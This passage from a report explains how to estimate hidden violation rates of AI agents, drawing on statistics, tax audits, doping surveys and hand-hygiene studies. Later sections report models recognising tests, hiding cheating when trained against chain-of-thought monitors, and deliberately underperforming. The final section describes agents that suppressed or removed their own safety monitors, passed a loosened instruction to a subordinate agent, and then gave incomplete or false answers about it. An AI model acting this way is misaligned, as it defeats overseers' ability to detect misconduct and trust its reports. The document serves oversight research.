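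*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an operator can reuse a judge's measured error rates for a new model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model it is grading. Suppose two models both break a rule in 5% of tasks, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant tasks for each. It catches 90% of the old model's violations but only 60% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model writes less reasoning. The judge will flag 5.45% of the old model's tasks and 3.95% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the old model's error rates gives estimated violation rates of 5% and 3.3%, so the new model appears to break the rule a third less often than it does.

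The same paper considers an alternative called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"), which doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the new model's own sessions, and the operator calculates

rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in all sessions − judge's rate in the sample).

If people find violations in 5% of the sample, while the judge flags 11% of the sample and 12% of all sessions, the estimate with *λ* = 1 is 5% + (12% − 11%) = 6%. A general tendency to flag too many sessions cancels out because it raises both of the judge's rates. The operator chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a nearly useless judge, *λ* is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human figure. The method requires a new set of human labels for each model, and these labels have to be right because it corrects the judge's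 errors but not the reviewers'.

### When nobody knows the error rates

*Latent class models* estimate the violation rate and the monitors' error rates together, using only the monitors' verdicts. They treat each session's true status as unobserved, or "latent". Hui and Walter introduced the best-known version for medical tests in 1980.

Estimating error rates without a perfect reference requires at least as many independent observed frequencies as unknowns. With *R* monitors and *S* separate groups of sessions, there are 2*R* error rates and *S* violation rates to estimate. Each group has 2ᴿ possible patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so it provides 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies.

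| Monitors | Groups of sessions | Unknowns | Observable frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

With *R* monitors and *S* groups of sessions, there are enough frequencies when *S*(2ᴿ − 1) is at least 2*R* + *S*. This simplifies to the condition given in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* that *S* must be at least *R* ÷ (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1). Two monitors therefore need at least two groups of sessions, while three need only one.

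With two monitors and one group of sessions, a wide range of violation rates and error rates can fit the same data. Suppose each monitor flags 9.8% of sessions and both flag 6.4%. If the monitors are equally accurate and err independently, the violation rate could be 10%, with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate. It could also be 14.9%, with 66% sensitivity and no false alarms, or 6.3%, with perfect sensitivity and a 3.7% false-alarm rate. All three produce the same flag rates, so collecting more sessions would not show which is correct.

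Adding a second group of sessions, such as customer-service sessions alongside coding sessions, can make it possible to estimate the error rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the true rates differ between the groups, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently given the true status. The second assumption is doubtful for AI monitors, because a monitor that reads code well may read customer complaints badly. That difference in accuracy would then appear in the estimates as a difference in violation rates.

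A third monitor avoids that assumption. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a widely used method for several raters of unknown quality. It starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each case is to be a violation, giving more weight to better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The operator cannot tell from the data alone which of the two classes is "violation", because swapping the labels would fit the data equally well, so the operator has to assume that the monitors are generally better than chance.

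#### Dependent errors

Latent class models are least reliable when monitors tend to make errors on the same cases. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

Researchers can add the dependence to the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, and the model included covariance terms like those in the formula for joint misses. But every dependent pair adds two unknowns, one for violations and one for compliant sessions. With three monitors, allowing all three pairs to be dependent would raise the number of unknowns from seven to 13, while the number of frequencies would stay at seven. The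 operator then has to use other knowledge to decide which pairs are independent. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the results always depend to some extent on the chosen model.

A good fit doesn't show that a latent class model's estimates are right. Suppose 10% of sessions contain violations, but half of those violations leave no trace in any record. Three monitors each independently flag 80% of the visible violations and 2% of all other sessions. A latent class model will fit these verdicts perfectly, but it will treat the invisible violations as compliant sessions. Its estimates will therefore be 5% for the violation rate and 80% for each monitor's sensitivity, when the true figures are 10% and 41%. Adding a fourth monitor that relies on the same records wouldn't reveal the error.

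### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same calculation works for violations. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 violations flagged by one monitor and 50 flagged by another, and 30 are on both lists. The second monitor caught 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that it catches about half of all violations. Its own 50 should then be half the total, so there are about

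60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100 violations.

The two lists contain 80 different violations, so about 20 are on neither. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 15 either way.

Only confirmed violations can go into this calculation. A false alarm usually appears on only one list, so including false alarms would make the overlap look too small and the total too large.

The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch violations independently. If the true total were 150, independent monitors that caught 60 and 50 violations would share only about 20. If both were better at catching obvious violations, they might share 30, and the formula would still give 100. Since most monitors catch the same violations easily, the result is usually closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the monitors tend to catch different violations. The two versions of Anthropic's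 offline monitor, with and without the chain of thought, caught different incidents, so lists from such a pair could overlap very little and make the estimate far too high.

### Random audits of taxpayers

Tax authorities have spent decades estimating hidden non-compliance. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) describes three approaches: examining a sample intensively, correcting statistically for what examiners miss, and comparing estimates from different data and models.

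*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that used the first approach. Tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly selected half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The researchers found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

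American estimates follow the same pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated that taxpayers under-report 63% of income covered by little or no outside information, but only 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. Better detection cannot explain this difference, because auditors can easily check wages against the employer's report and so should find a larger share of any evasion there, unless the employer helps to hide the payment and the report is false too.

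For AI monitoring, this supports collecting records from parties the agent does not control, such as a payment provider. It also suggests estimating the violation rate separately for actions with and without such records. An average over both could look low because most actions are easy to check.

#### Differences between examiners

Selecting tax returns at random doesn't reveal evasion that the examiner overlooks. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used differences between IRS examiners to estimate how much evasion they missed. If one examiner finds twice as much evasion as another on similar returns, the second is probably missing at least half. His model has one equation for the amount a taxpayer evades and another for the fraction an examiner detects. It allows a separate detection rate for each examiner with at least 15 cases.

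Feinstein estimated that examiners detected about half of all evasion. To estimate the total, he multiplied detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% confidence intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4. The IRS derived its own multipliers differently, partly by re-examining returns with information the first examiners lacked. For 1982, Feinstein put evasion by people who filed returns at $47 billion, and the IRS at $46.2 billion. This close agreement is good evidence that the estimates are roughly the right size. But both methods scale up findings from the same audit programme, so both could omit evasion that its examiners had no means of finding.

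The method measures differences between examiners much better than it measures their absolute skill. If examiners find evasion on 5% of returns, it may be that 5% of taxpayers evade and the examiners catch them all, or that 10% evade and the examiners catch half. Feinstein's model uses assumptions about the statistical distributions to separate these possibilities, in effect treating the best examiners as a benchmark. Those examiners' estimated detection rate ranged from about 75% to over 90% across versions of the model. One version implied that examiners were worse at detecting false deductions than hidden income, which Feinstein found troubling because deductions leave a paper trail.

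He also assumed that examiners never report evasion that did not happen. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* objects that appeals and courts reverse some of the examiners' findings, and that the IRS's use of this method may magnify those findings. An AI company that compared its reviewers this way would face the same problem. The method would treat the reviewer who reports the most violations as the most skilled, even if that reviewer were only the strictest.

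#### What no examiner looked for

Comparing examiners who all follow the same procedure reveals nothing about evasion that the procedure cannot find. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2025, first version 2021), Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues studied 105,167 random IRS audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that taxpayers had not reported 4.0% of their true income. The official estimate, which corrects for missed evasion by a method like Feinstein's, was 11%. The detected share was 4% to 5% in most income groups, but 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners.

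Guyton and colleagues tested whether the richest taxpayers were simply more honest by looking at people who disclosed hidden foreign accounts after the government began a crackdown. Random audits had examined 41 people who later reported an account in a tax haven for the first time. The audits included a check on whether they had met the reporting rules, but auditors flagged fewer than five of them. They also flagged fewer than five of 98 people who later joined a voluntary disclosure programme. These samples are small, and they exclude anyone who stopped evading because an audit had caught them, which makes the audits look worse. But the researchers also found far more high earners on the disclosure lists than would be expected from the random audits.

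The audits also missed unreported income in private businesses, because auditors who examined the owner of a complex business usually didn't check whether the business itself had reported its income correctly. A smaller programme of random audits of one type of private business found that about 20% of net income went unreported, five times what the audits of individuals had detected in such businesses.

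The clearest check compared random audits with the IRS's ordinary, targeted ones. Each year the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01%, and auditors recommended additional tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The random audits implied that this figure was less than 0.05%. Even if everyone outside the targeted audits had paid everything they owed, the random-audit estimate would have been far too low.

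An AI company can make the same comparison. If confirmed alarms, user complaints and outside reports contain more violations than a random sample implies for all traffic, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the people judging the sample are probably missing violations. Guyton and colleagues attribute the failure to the audit procedures of that period rather than to random selection. Better records and specialist examiners could have made the same random sample much more informative.

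### Three kinds of doping estimate

The athlete biological passport has the same problem, because nobody knows how many athletes dope without being caught. Laboratory tests, blood profiles and anonymous surveys give very different estimates of how common doping is.

Laboratory tests give the lowest figures. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports positive results from 0.5% of tests at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and 3.6% at that year's Pan-Arab Games. These figures leave out doping with drugs that had left the body before the test or with methods the laboratory could not detect.

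Sottas and colleagues (2011) analysed 7,289 blood samples collected from 2,737 track and field athletes between 2001 and 2009. They compared the distribution of blood values with the distributions expected with and without doping, and estimated the prevalence of blood doping at 14% overall, ranging from 1% to 48% between groups. This method doesn't require deciding whether any individual athlete doped, but it depends on having the right reference distributions, and it doesn't cover drugs such as steroids.

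#### Hiding the individual answer

Surveys ask the athletes, who know the truth but have good reason to deny it. *Randomised response* protects them by adding noise to their answers. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used at the two events in 2011. An athlete thought of somebody whose birthday she knew. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, she answered a question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, she answered a question about whether she had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question she had answered.

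About a third of the athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should answer yes. That gives a "yes" from one-sixth of all athletes whether or not anybody dopes. The estimated share of dopers is therefore

(share answering yes − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with error rates that the researchers chose. If about 46% of athletes answer yes, the estimate is about 44%. In the first analysis, Ulrich and others (2018) estimated 43.6% for the World Championships and 57.1% for the Pan-Arab Games.

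People seem to admit more when they have greater privacy. In one German study, 0.2% of elite athletes admitted doping when researchers asked them directly, compared with an estimated 6.8% under randomised response. The rate in official tests was 0.81%.

#### The dispute over the surveys

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reported much lower estimates from a second survey at the same events. The survey gave athletes four statements about birthdays, each with a 50% chance of being true, and one about doping. Athletes reported only how many were true, with zero and five sharing one answer.

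| Evidence from 2011 | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive laboratory tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Counting survey (95% interval) | 21.2% (9.7–32.7%) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4%) |
| Two-question survey (95% interval) | 43.6% (39.4–47.9%) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8%) |

At the World Championships, the same athletes completed both surveys, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap there. Petróczi and colleagues argue that high estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth, and that most similar studies put doping between 0% and 25%. They stress that many respondents don't follow the instructions. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those other studies mostly covered less competitive events. The 2018 analysis tested several kinds of non-compliance, and its estimates of doping at the two events were still at least 30% and 45%.

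Random answering alone would not explain the high figures. If 30% of the athletes at the World Championships had chosen yes or no at random, the estimate for the others would fall only from 43.6% to about 41%. Other misunderstandings could have a larger effect.

The counting survey clearly had a problem, because the average count should be two if nobody dopes and higher if anybody does, but it was 1.80 at the World Championships and 1.95 at the Pan-Arab Games. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes ignored the question and chose a low number, and estimated that 32% of respondents at the World Championships did this. Ulrich and colleagues instead assumed that athletes left out some true statements, deliberately or because they lost count. Under that assumption, the same answers implied that at least 37% of athletes at the World Championships and at least 40% at the Pan-Arab Games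 had doped. Overall, the two models fitted about equally well. When Ulrich and colleagues simulated answers under their own assumptions with 55% doping, Petróczi's model fitted them closely but estimated 11.2%.

Answers to a control question support the higher doping estimates. At the Pan-Arab Games, the counting survey implied that only 8.6% of athletes took dietary supplements, while the two-question survey and earlier research both put the figure at about 70%. However, Petróczi and colleagues cite another study in which the two methods gave similar estimates for the use of certain supplements (63% and 59%) but different ones for doping (13% and 55%). The counting method can therefore give a plausible estimate when the question isn't sensitive, and the disagreement about doping remains unresolved.

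The three kinds of evidence also measure different things, so their figures would differ somewhat even if all three were perfect. A laboratory result covers one moment, blood profiles cover one family of methods, and the surveys cover any knowing violation in a year. The surveys are still good evidence that laboratory positives greatly understate doping at the World Championships, because the lowest survey interval there starts at about 19 times the laboratory figure. At the Pan-Arab Games, the counting survey's interval includes the laboratory figure, so the same conclusion depends on the two-question survey.

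### Planted violations

An AI operator can plant violations and check whether its monitors catch them, which tax and anti-doping authorities can rarely do. The operator knows the right answer in advance and doesn't have to wait for real violations. If a monitor flags 170 of 200 planted violations, its sensitivity for cases of that kind is about 85%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 89%.

The result may not apply to violations that nobody thought to plant. If the IRS had tested its examiners with unreported self-employment income, they would probably have done well, but the IRS would have learned nothing about how well they find offshore accounts. An operator can reduce this problem by basing planted cases on real incidents, user complaints and the different ways an agent could exceed its authority. The operator should report sensitivity separately for each type of violation, because an overall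 figure depends on how many of each type were planted.

Planted cases can also test human reviewers. Feinstein suggested having outstanding examiners establish how much evasion a set of reference cases contained, then using those cases to calibrate the other examiners. A company could do the same with sessions that specialists have studied for days, mixing them into the ordinary review queue. It should also include compliant sessions, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

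### Random samples of unflagged traffic

To find out how often a monitor misses violations, an operator has to examine sessions that it passed. Suppose the monitor flags 12,000 of a million sessions, and careful review confirms violations in 2,000 of them. Reviewers then examine 10,000 sessions drawn at random from the 988,000 it passed, and find two violations. At that rate, the monitor missed about 198 violations in total, so it caught 2,000 of about 2,200, a sensitivity of 91%.

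This estimate needs no assumption about the monitor's error rates or about independence between monitors. But it is scaled up from only two violations, so chance alone could put the number missed between about 24 and 710, and the sensitivity between 74% and 99%. The reviewers could narrow these ranges by examining more sessions or choosing them more efficiently.

The IRS audits a larger share of high earners and gives each of their returns less weight in the overall estimate. An operator could similarly examine one in 20 sessions in which an agent had administrator rights and one in 1,000 of the others. Each violation found would count as 20 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimate is unbiased wherever the missed violations are, but it is less precise if most of them are in the second group. Every session must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct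 for leaving out a group entirely.

Reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimate of missed violations. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations in the unflagged sample, the estimate will be 200 when the true number is about 400. Unflagged violations may also be unusually hard for people to recognise, so reviewers may be less accurate on unflagged sessions than on flagged ones.

### When a sample contains no violations

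A sample with no violations still gives an upper limit on the violation rate. With *n* random sessions, perfect reviewers and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. The earlier figure of 30,000 clean sessions also comes from this rule. For 3,000 sessions the limit is about 0.1%. A higher rate would rarely have produced a sample with no violations, but this doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 0.1%.

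If reviewers catch only a share *s* of violations, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*s* × *n*). At 80% sensitivity, the limit is 0.125%. The operator also has to estimate *s*, so a cautious calculation uses the lower end of the interval for *s*.

False alarms raise the upper limit on the violation rate much more. A judge with 99% specificity would flag about 30 of 3,000 compliant sessions, so a sample with no flags would suggest that the judge was broken or that its specificity was higher than the operator thought. If the judge flags exactly 30 sessions and has 90% sensitivity, the best estimate of the violation rate is close to zero. But chance could have produced 30 flags even if the underlying flag rate were as high as about 1.36%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the upper limit is therefore about 0.4%, four times the limit with perfect reviewers. If the judge's specificity were really 99.2%,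 the limit would be about 0.6%.

The operator can recover most of the loss by having specialists examine the 30 flagged sessions. If they correctly clear all 30, the only judge errors left to account for are missed violations, and the limit returns to about 0.11%. This takes far less work than having the specialists read all 3,000 sessions.

The rule of three also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 3,000 sessions come from 100 customers, 30 from each, and an agent's behaviour depends mainly on how a customer has configured it, the sample is closer to 100 observations than to 3,000. The limit could then be as high as 3%. Drawing one session from each of 3,000 customers would give a much lower limit for the same amount of review.

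## Behaviour that changes because it is measured

The estimates described so far assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anybody measures it. That assumption can fail in several ways. A person or a model may behave better while somebody is watching. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid alarms without behaving better. An agent with enough access can switch the monitor off. An extra indicator can help with each of these problems, but one that solves the first may be useless against the others.

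### Hand-washing near an auditor

Hospitals often send auditors to watch how well staff clean their hands. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) tested whether the auditors' presence changes staff behaviour. For eight months, an electronic system on two organ transplant wards recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub. The auditors wore electronic tags, so the researchers could work out which dispensers the auditors could see.

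When an auditor could see a dispenser, staff used it an average of 3.75 times an hour. Dispensers elsewhere on the wards averaged 1.48 uses an hour at the same time, so the time of day does not explain the difference. Location does not explain it either, because the dispensers that auditors could see had averaged only 1.07 before the week of the audit. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so auditors probably did not just arrive at busy moments. Srigley and colleagues found the rise only in the hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

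These figures count dispenser uses, not how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* comes closer to measuring that, because sensors in a Brazilian intensive care unit also detected when staff should have cleaned their hands. In one phase, human observers recorded 64.7% compliance while the sensors recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, an improved version of the sensors recorded only 40.3%. The two methods had agreed fairly well when they ran together, so miscounting by the observers cannot explain most of the drop, and staff were behaving differently when no observer was present.

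The sensors were valuable because they kept recording after the observer left. If the hospital had run them only during audits, their agreement with the observer would have seemed to confirm that compliance was about 65% to 70%.

The improvement also disappears quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues) found about 2.5 times as many hand-cleaning events in the room nearest the auditor, but the increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found that hand-cleaning in a German intensive care unit returned to its old level as soon as observation stopped.

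The German observer recorded 70% adherence, and Rahe and colleagues estimated that it was about 53% without an observer. They based this on a 24% reduction, but their average count was a third lower without an observer (2.6 events per patient per hour, compared with 3.9), which would put adherence at about 47%. A well-known hygiene specialist had previously recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit, so the size of the effect probably also depends on who is watching. As with patients' self-reports, a fixed correction would not be reliable.

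Secret observation avoids the problem only while it remains secret. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital employees describe nurses who recognised the auditors and warned their colleagues. Some hospitals recruited students as observers, but staff identified them too after about a month.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Regulators used to test car emissions mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and made them less effective on the road.

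Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment and published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. The measurements could not show why the Volkswagens exceeded the limit, and regulators needed another year of tests and questions before the company admitted using software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

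A more accurate laboratory instrument would have given the same reassuring result, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory. In 2017 the European Union therefore began to require new car models to pass a road test as well. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, because driving conditions vary more on the road and measurement errors are larger. A car's software can detect a laboratory test because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. A road test is harder to detect, but it still has recognisable features, such as its 90 to 120 minute length and its fixed mix of town, country and motorway driving.

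### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognize the signs of a test during training, without anyone writing software for that purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports how often two OpenAI models mentioned in their reasoning that somebody was evaluating them. The study also tested a training method meant to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information.

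| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Takes a covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |

In a separate training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

To test whether mentioning evaluation changes a model's behaviour, researchers edited o3's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert behaviour increased when they removed remarks about evaluation and decreased when they added such remarks. This is direct evidence that reasoning about a test can change behaviour. The added remarks might also work partly by reminding the model to behave well, whatever it believes about its situation.

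Stated awareness cannot account for all of the improvement after training. Even if every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned an evaluation would otherwise have contained a covert action, its rate would have been at most 4.9%, still far below the original 13%. For o4-mini, the equivalent limit is 5.8%, against an original 8.7%. Stated awareness could therefore explain at most about 36% of o3's improvement and 65% of o4-mini's. Unstated awareness could explain more, and these data cannot rule it out. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI suggests awareness as one possible reason for the smaller reduction, but it measured deception differently in those conversations.

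#### Reasoning about who is checking

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards or oversight that are not part of the scenario the model has been given. In one test, o3 considered breaking an instruction not to use code, reasoned that somebody would see the code run, and decided to obey. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, because a model can do it without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use.

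A model that metagames more does not reliably behave better. During o3's capability training, metagaming increased, but in one test misconduct fluctuated with no significant net change. In the later stages of training, metagaming and misconduct sometimes moved in the same direction. In a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

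OpenAI does not know whether the model improved on the log test because its motives improved or because it stopped writing down its metagaming. Incentives also affect how often the model mentions a test. In the underperformance test, the instructions identified it as an evaluation. The model mentioned this more often as training progressed only when a high score would have blocked its release, not when a low score would have.

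Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These shares are probably underestimates, because they include only reasoning that the models wrote down and OpenAI's search flagged. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of being in deployment. Still, a model that behaves well because it expects a monitor may behave badly when it concludes that nobody keeps records, for example because a customer's data are sensitive.

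#### The 2026 results

Later studies separate a model's recognition that it is being evaluated from the effects of that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. All six distinguished evaluation from deployment internally at some layers. A model can make this distinction without mentioning it in its text or changing its answer, so the paper measures the internal distinction, its appearance in the text and its effect on the answer separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and reports that the internal signals persist when researchers reword the prompts, and that researchers could manipulate the signals by altering the models' activations.

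A model's behaviour may depend as much on how it interprets a test's purpose as on whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models are more likely to do what a prompt asks when they interpret it as a test of ability. A model that interprets a harmful request this way might therefore behave worse than one that doesn't recognise a test at all. The paper recommends reporting each interpretation separately instead of counting all mentions of a test together.

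Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a model contrasting beliefs and measure how its behaviour changes. If the model does whatever it believes a grader rewards, good conduct in a test is poor evidence of how it will act when it believes something else. According to Apollo Research's summary, the result shows that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking.

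It is therefore well established that models can recognise when they are being tested, and experiments show that this can change their behaviour. The size of the effect in deployed agents is much less certain. The evidence comes mainly from tests, edited reasoning and altered activations, whereas the hospital studies compared ordinary work with and without an observer. Apollo Research found signs of recognition in Astra, but these do not show how often the model would have acted differently if it had not recognised the test.

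A second staged test built like the first adds little, because the model can recognise it by the same signs. Records of real work are the closest equivalent to a road test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The model may have recognised those tests, or the tests may not have included the relevant situations. In either case, an operator needs to collect records from real use continuously.

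### Training against a monitor

Developers can also make an indicator unreliable by using it to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the patterns in high-scoring attempts more common. If the grader penalises reasoning that mentions misconduct, a model can raise its score by stopping the misconduct or by continuing it without mentioning it.

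Suppose a model cheats in 60 of 100 attempts at a coding task. In 45 of these it admits the cheating in its reasoning, and in the other 15 its reasoning looks innocent. Cheating always earns one point, while honest work succeeds half the time and so earns half a point on average. A monitor catches all the admitted cheating and none of the rest. Developers then subtract one point whenever the monitor raises an alarm, so admitted cheating earns nothing, but cheating with innocent-looking reasoning still earns one point.

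A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by exp(*t* × average reward), where *t* is the amount of training, and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With *t* = 3, the results are:

| | Before training | After training with the penalty | After training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 34% | 13% |
| Cheating that the reasoning admits | 45% | 9% | 65% |
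| Cheating behind innocent-looking reasoning | 15% | 57% | 22% |
| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | 75% | 13% | 75% |

With the penalty, alarms fall from 45% of attempts to 9%, although cheating rises from 60% to 66%. The penalty keeps cheating below the 87% it would otherwise have reached, but most of that benefit is temporary. At *t* = 6, the model cheats in 88% of attempts even with the penalty, and the monitor catches fewer than 1% of those. The model does not need to plan any concealment, because training selects the attempts that happened to avoid the penalty.

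Real training is more complicated, but the same problem has appeared in practice. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's finding that directly optimising a chain of thought may improve performance in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* also notes that the company's agents found more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as it increased reinforcement learning.

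#### Grading by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally gone against its own advice by letting some of the graders used to train recent models read the models' chains of thought. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it automatically. The nonprofit Redwood Research read an early draft of the company's account and assessed its evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

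OpenAI found no clear sign of damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning in experiments, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it measured did not change substantially.

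Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. But the evidence cannot rule out that the training suppressed a rare kind of statement. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, this would have affected only about 15 training attempts in a million. The model could still have learned to stop mentioning the goal, and its monitorability score would not have changed because it is based on other kinds of behaviour. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

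The account's credibility also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI, because some of its claims rest on evidence that OpenAI did not share. Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system during the training of three models, including Claude Mythos, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

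#### Keeping a monitor out of training

Developers keep some monitors out of training so that they can still tell whether training worked. If alarms disappear after developers train against a monitor, the model may have improved or it may have learned to avoid the alarms. A second monitor that was not used in training can help show which happened. OpenAI currently tests new ways of detecting metagaming against the examples its models still write down, while that text remains readable enough to study.

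The drawback is that developers don't use everything they know about a model's faults. They can instead train on verified outcomes, such as whether the code really works, and leave the reasoning unscored. This reduces the pressure on the reasoning but doesn't remove it, because rewarding a model for its answers can also change how it reasons, as Redwood Research points out. Models trained on the outputs of older models may also pick up the older models' habits.

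Selection pressure can also build up without a formal reward. When a monitor catches misconduct in deployment, developers often turn the case into a test and adjust the next model until it passes. OpenAI warns that this can repeatedly select for misconduct that depends on whether a monitor is present. A monitor can therefore lose its value over several generations of models even if no grader uses its score.

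If training has removed a signal from the chain of thought, another monitor that reads the same text will not recover it. Evidence of the action itself, such as a test that the agent could not see or a record of changed files, is more useful. A probe on the model's activations may also help if developers have not trained against it. The operator also needs fresh test cases. In the coding example, the monitor would still catch 75% of the cheating in transcripts saved before training, but it now catches only 13% of cheating.

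### Agents that weaken their own monitors

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misconduct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that both agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company and that neither was attacking anything. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the models involved were already available to the public.

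On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build tests from staff feedback on Slack, without posting anything there. The agent first treated automatic safety alerts as exempt from this condition, but then suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its monitor while copying part of a program from an example. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra passed the work to a subordinate agent and gave it a looser version of that instruction, which both agents then treated as permission. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it had not.

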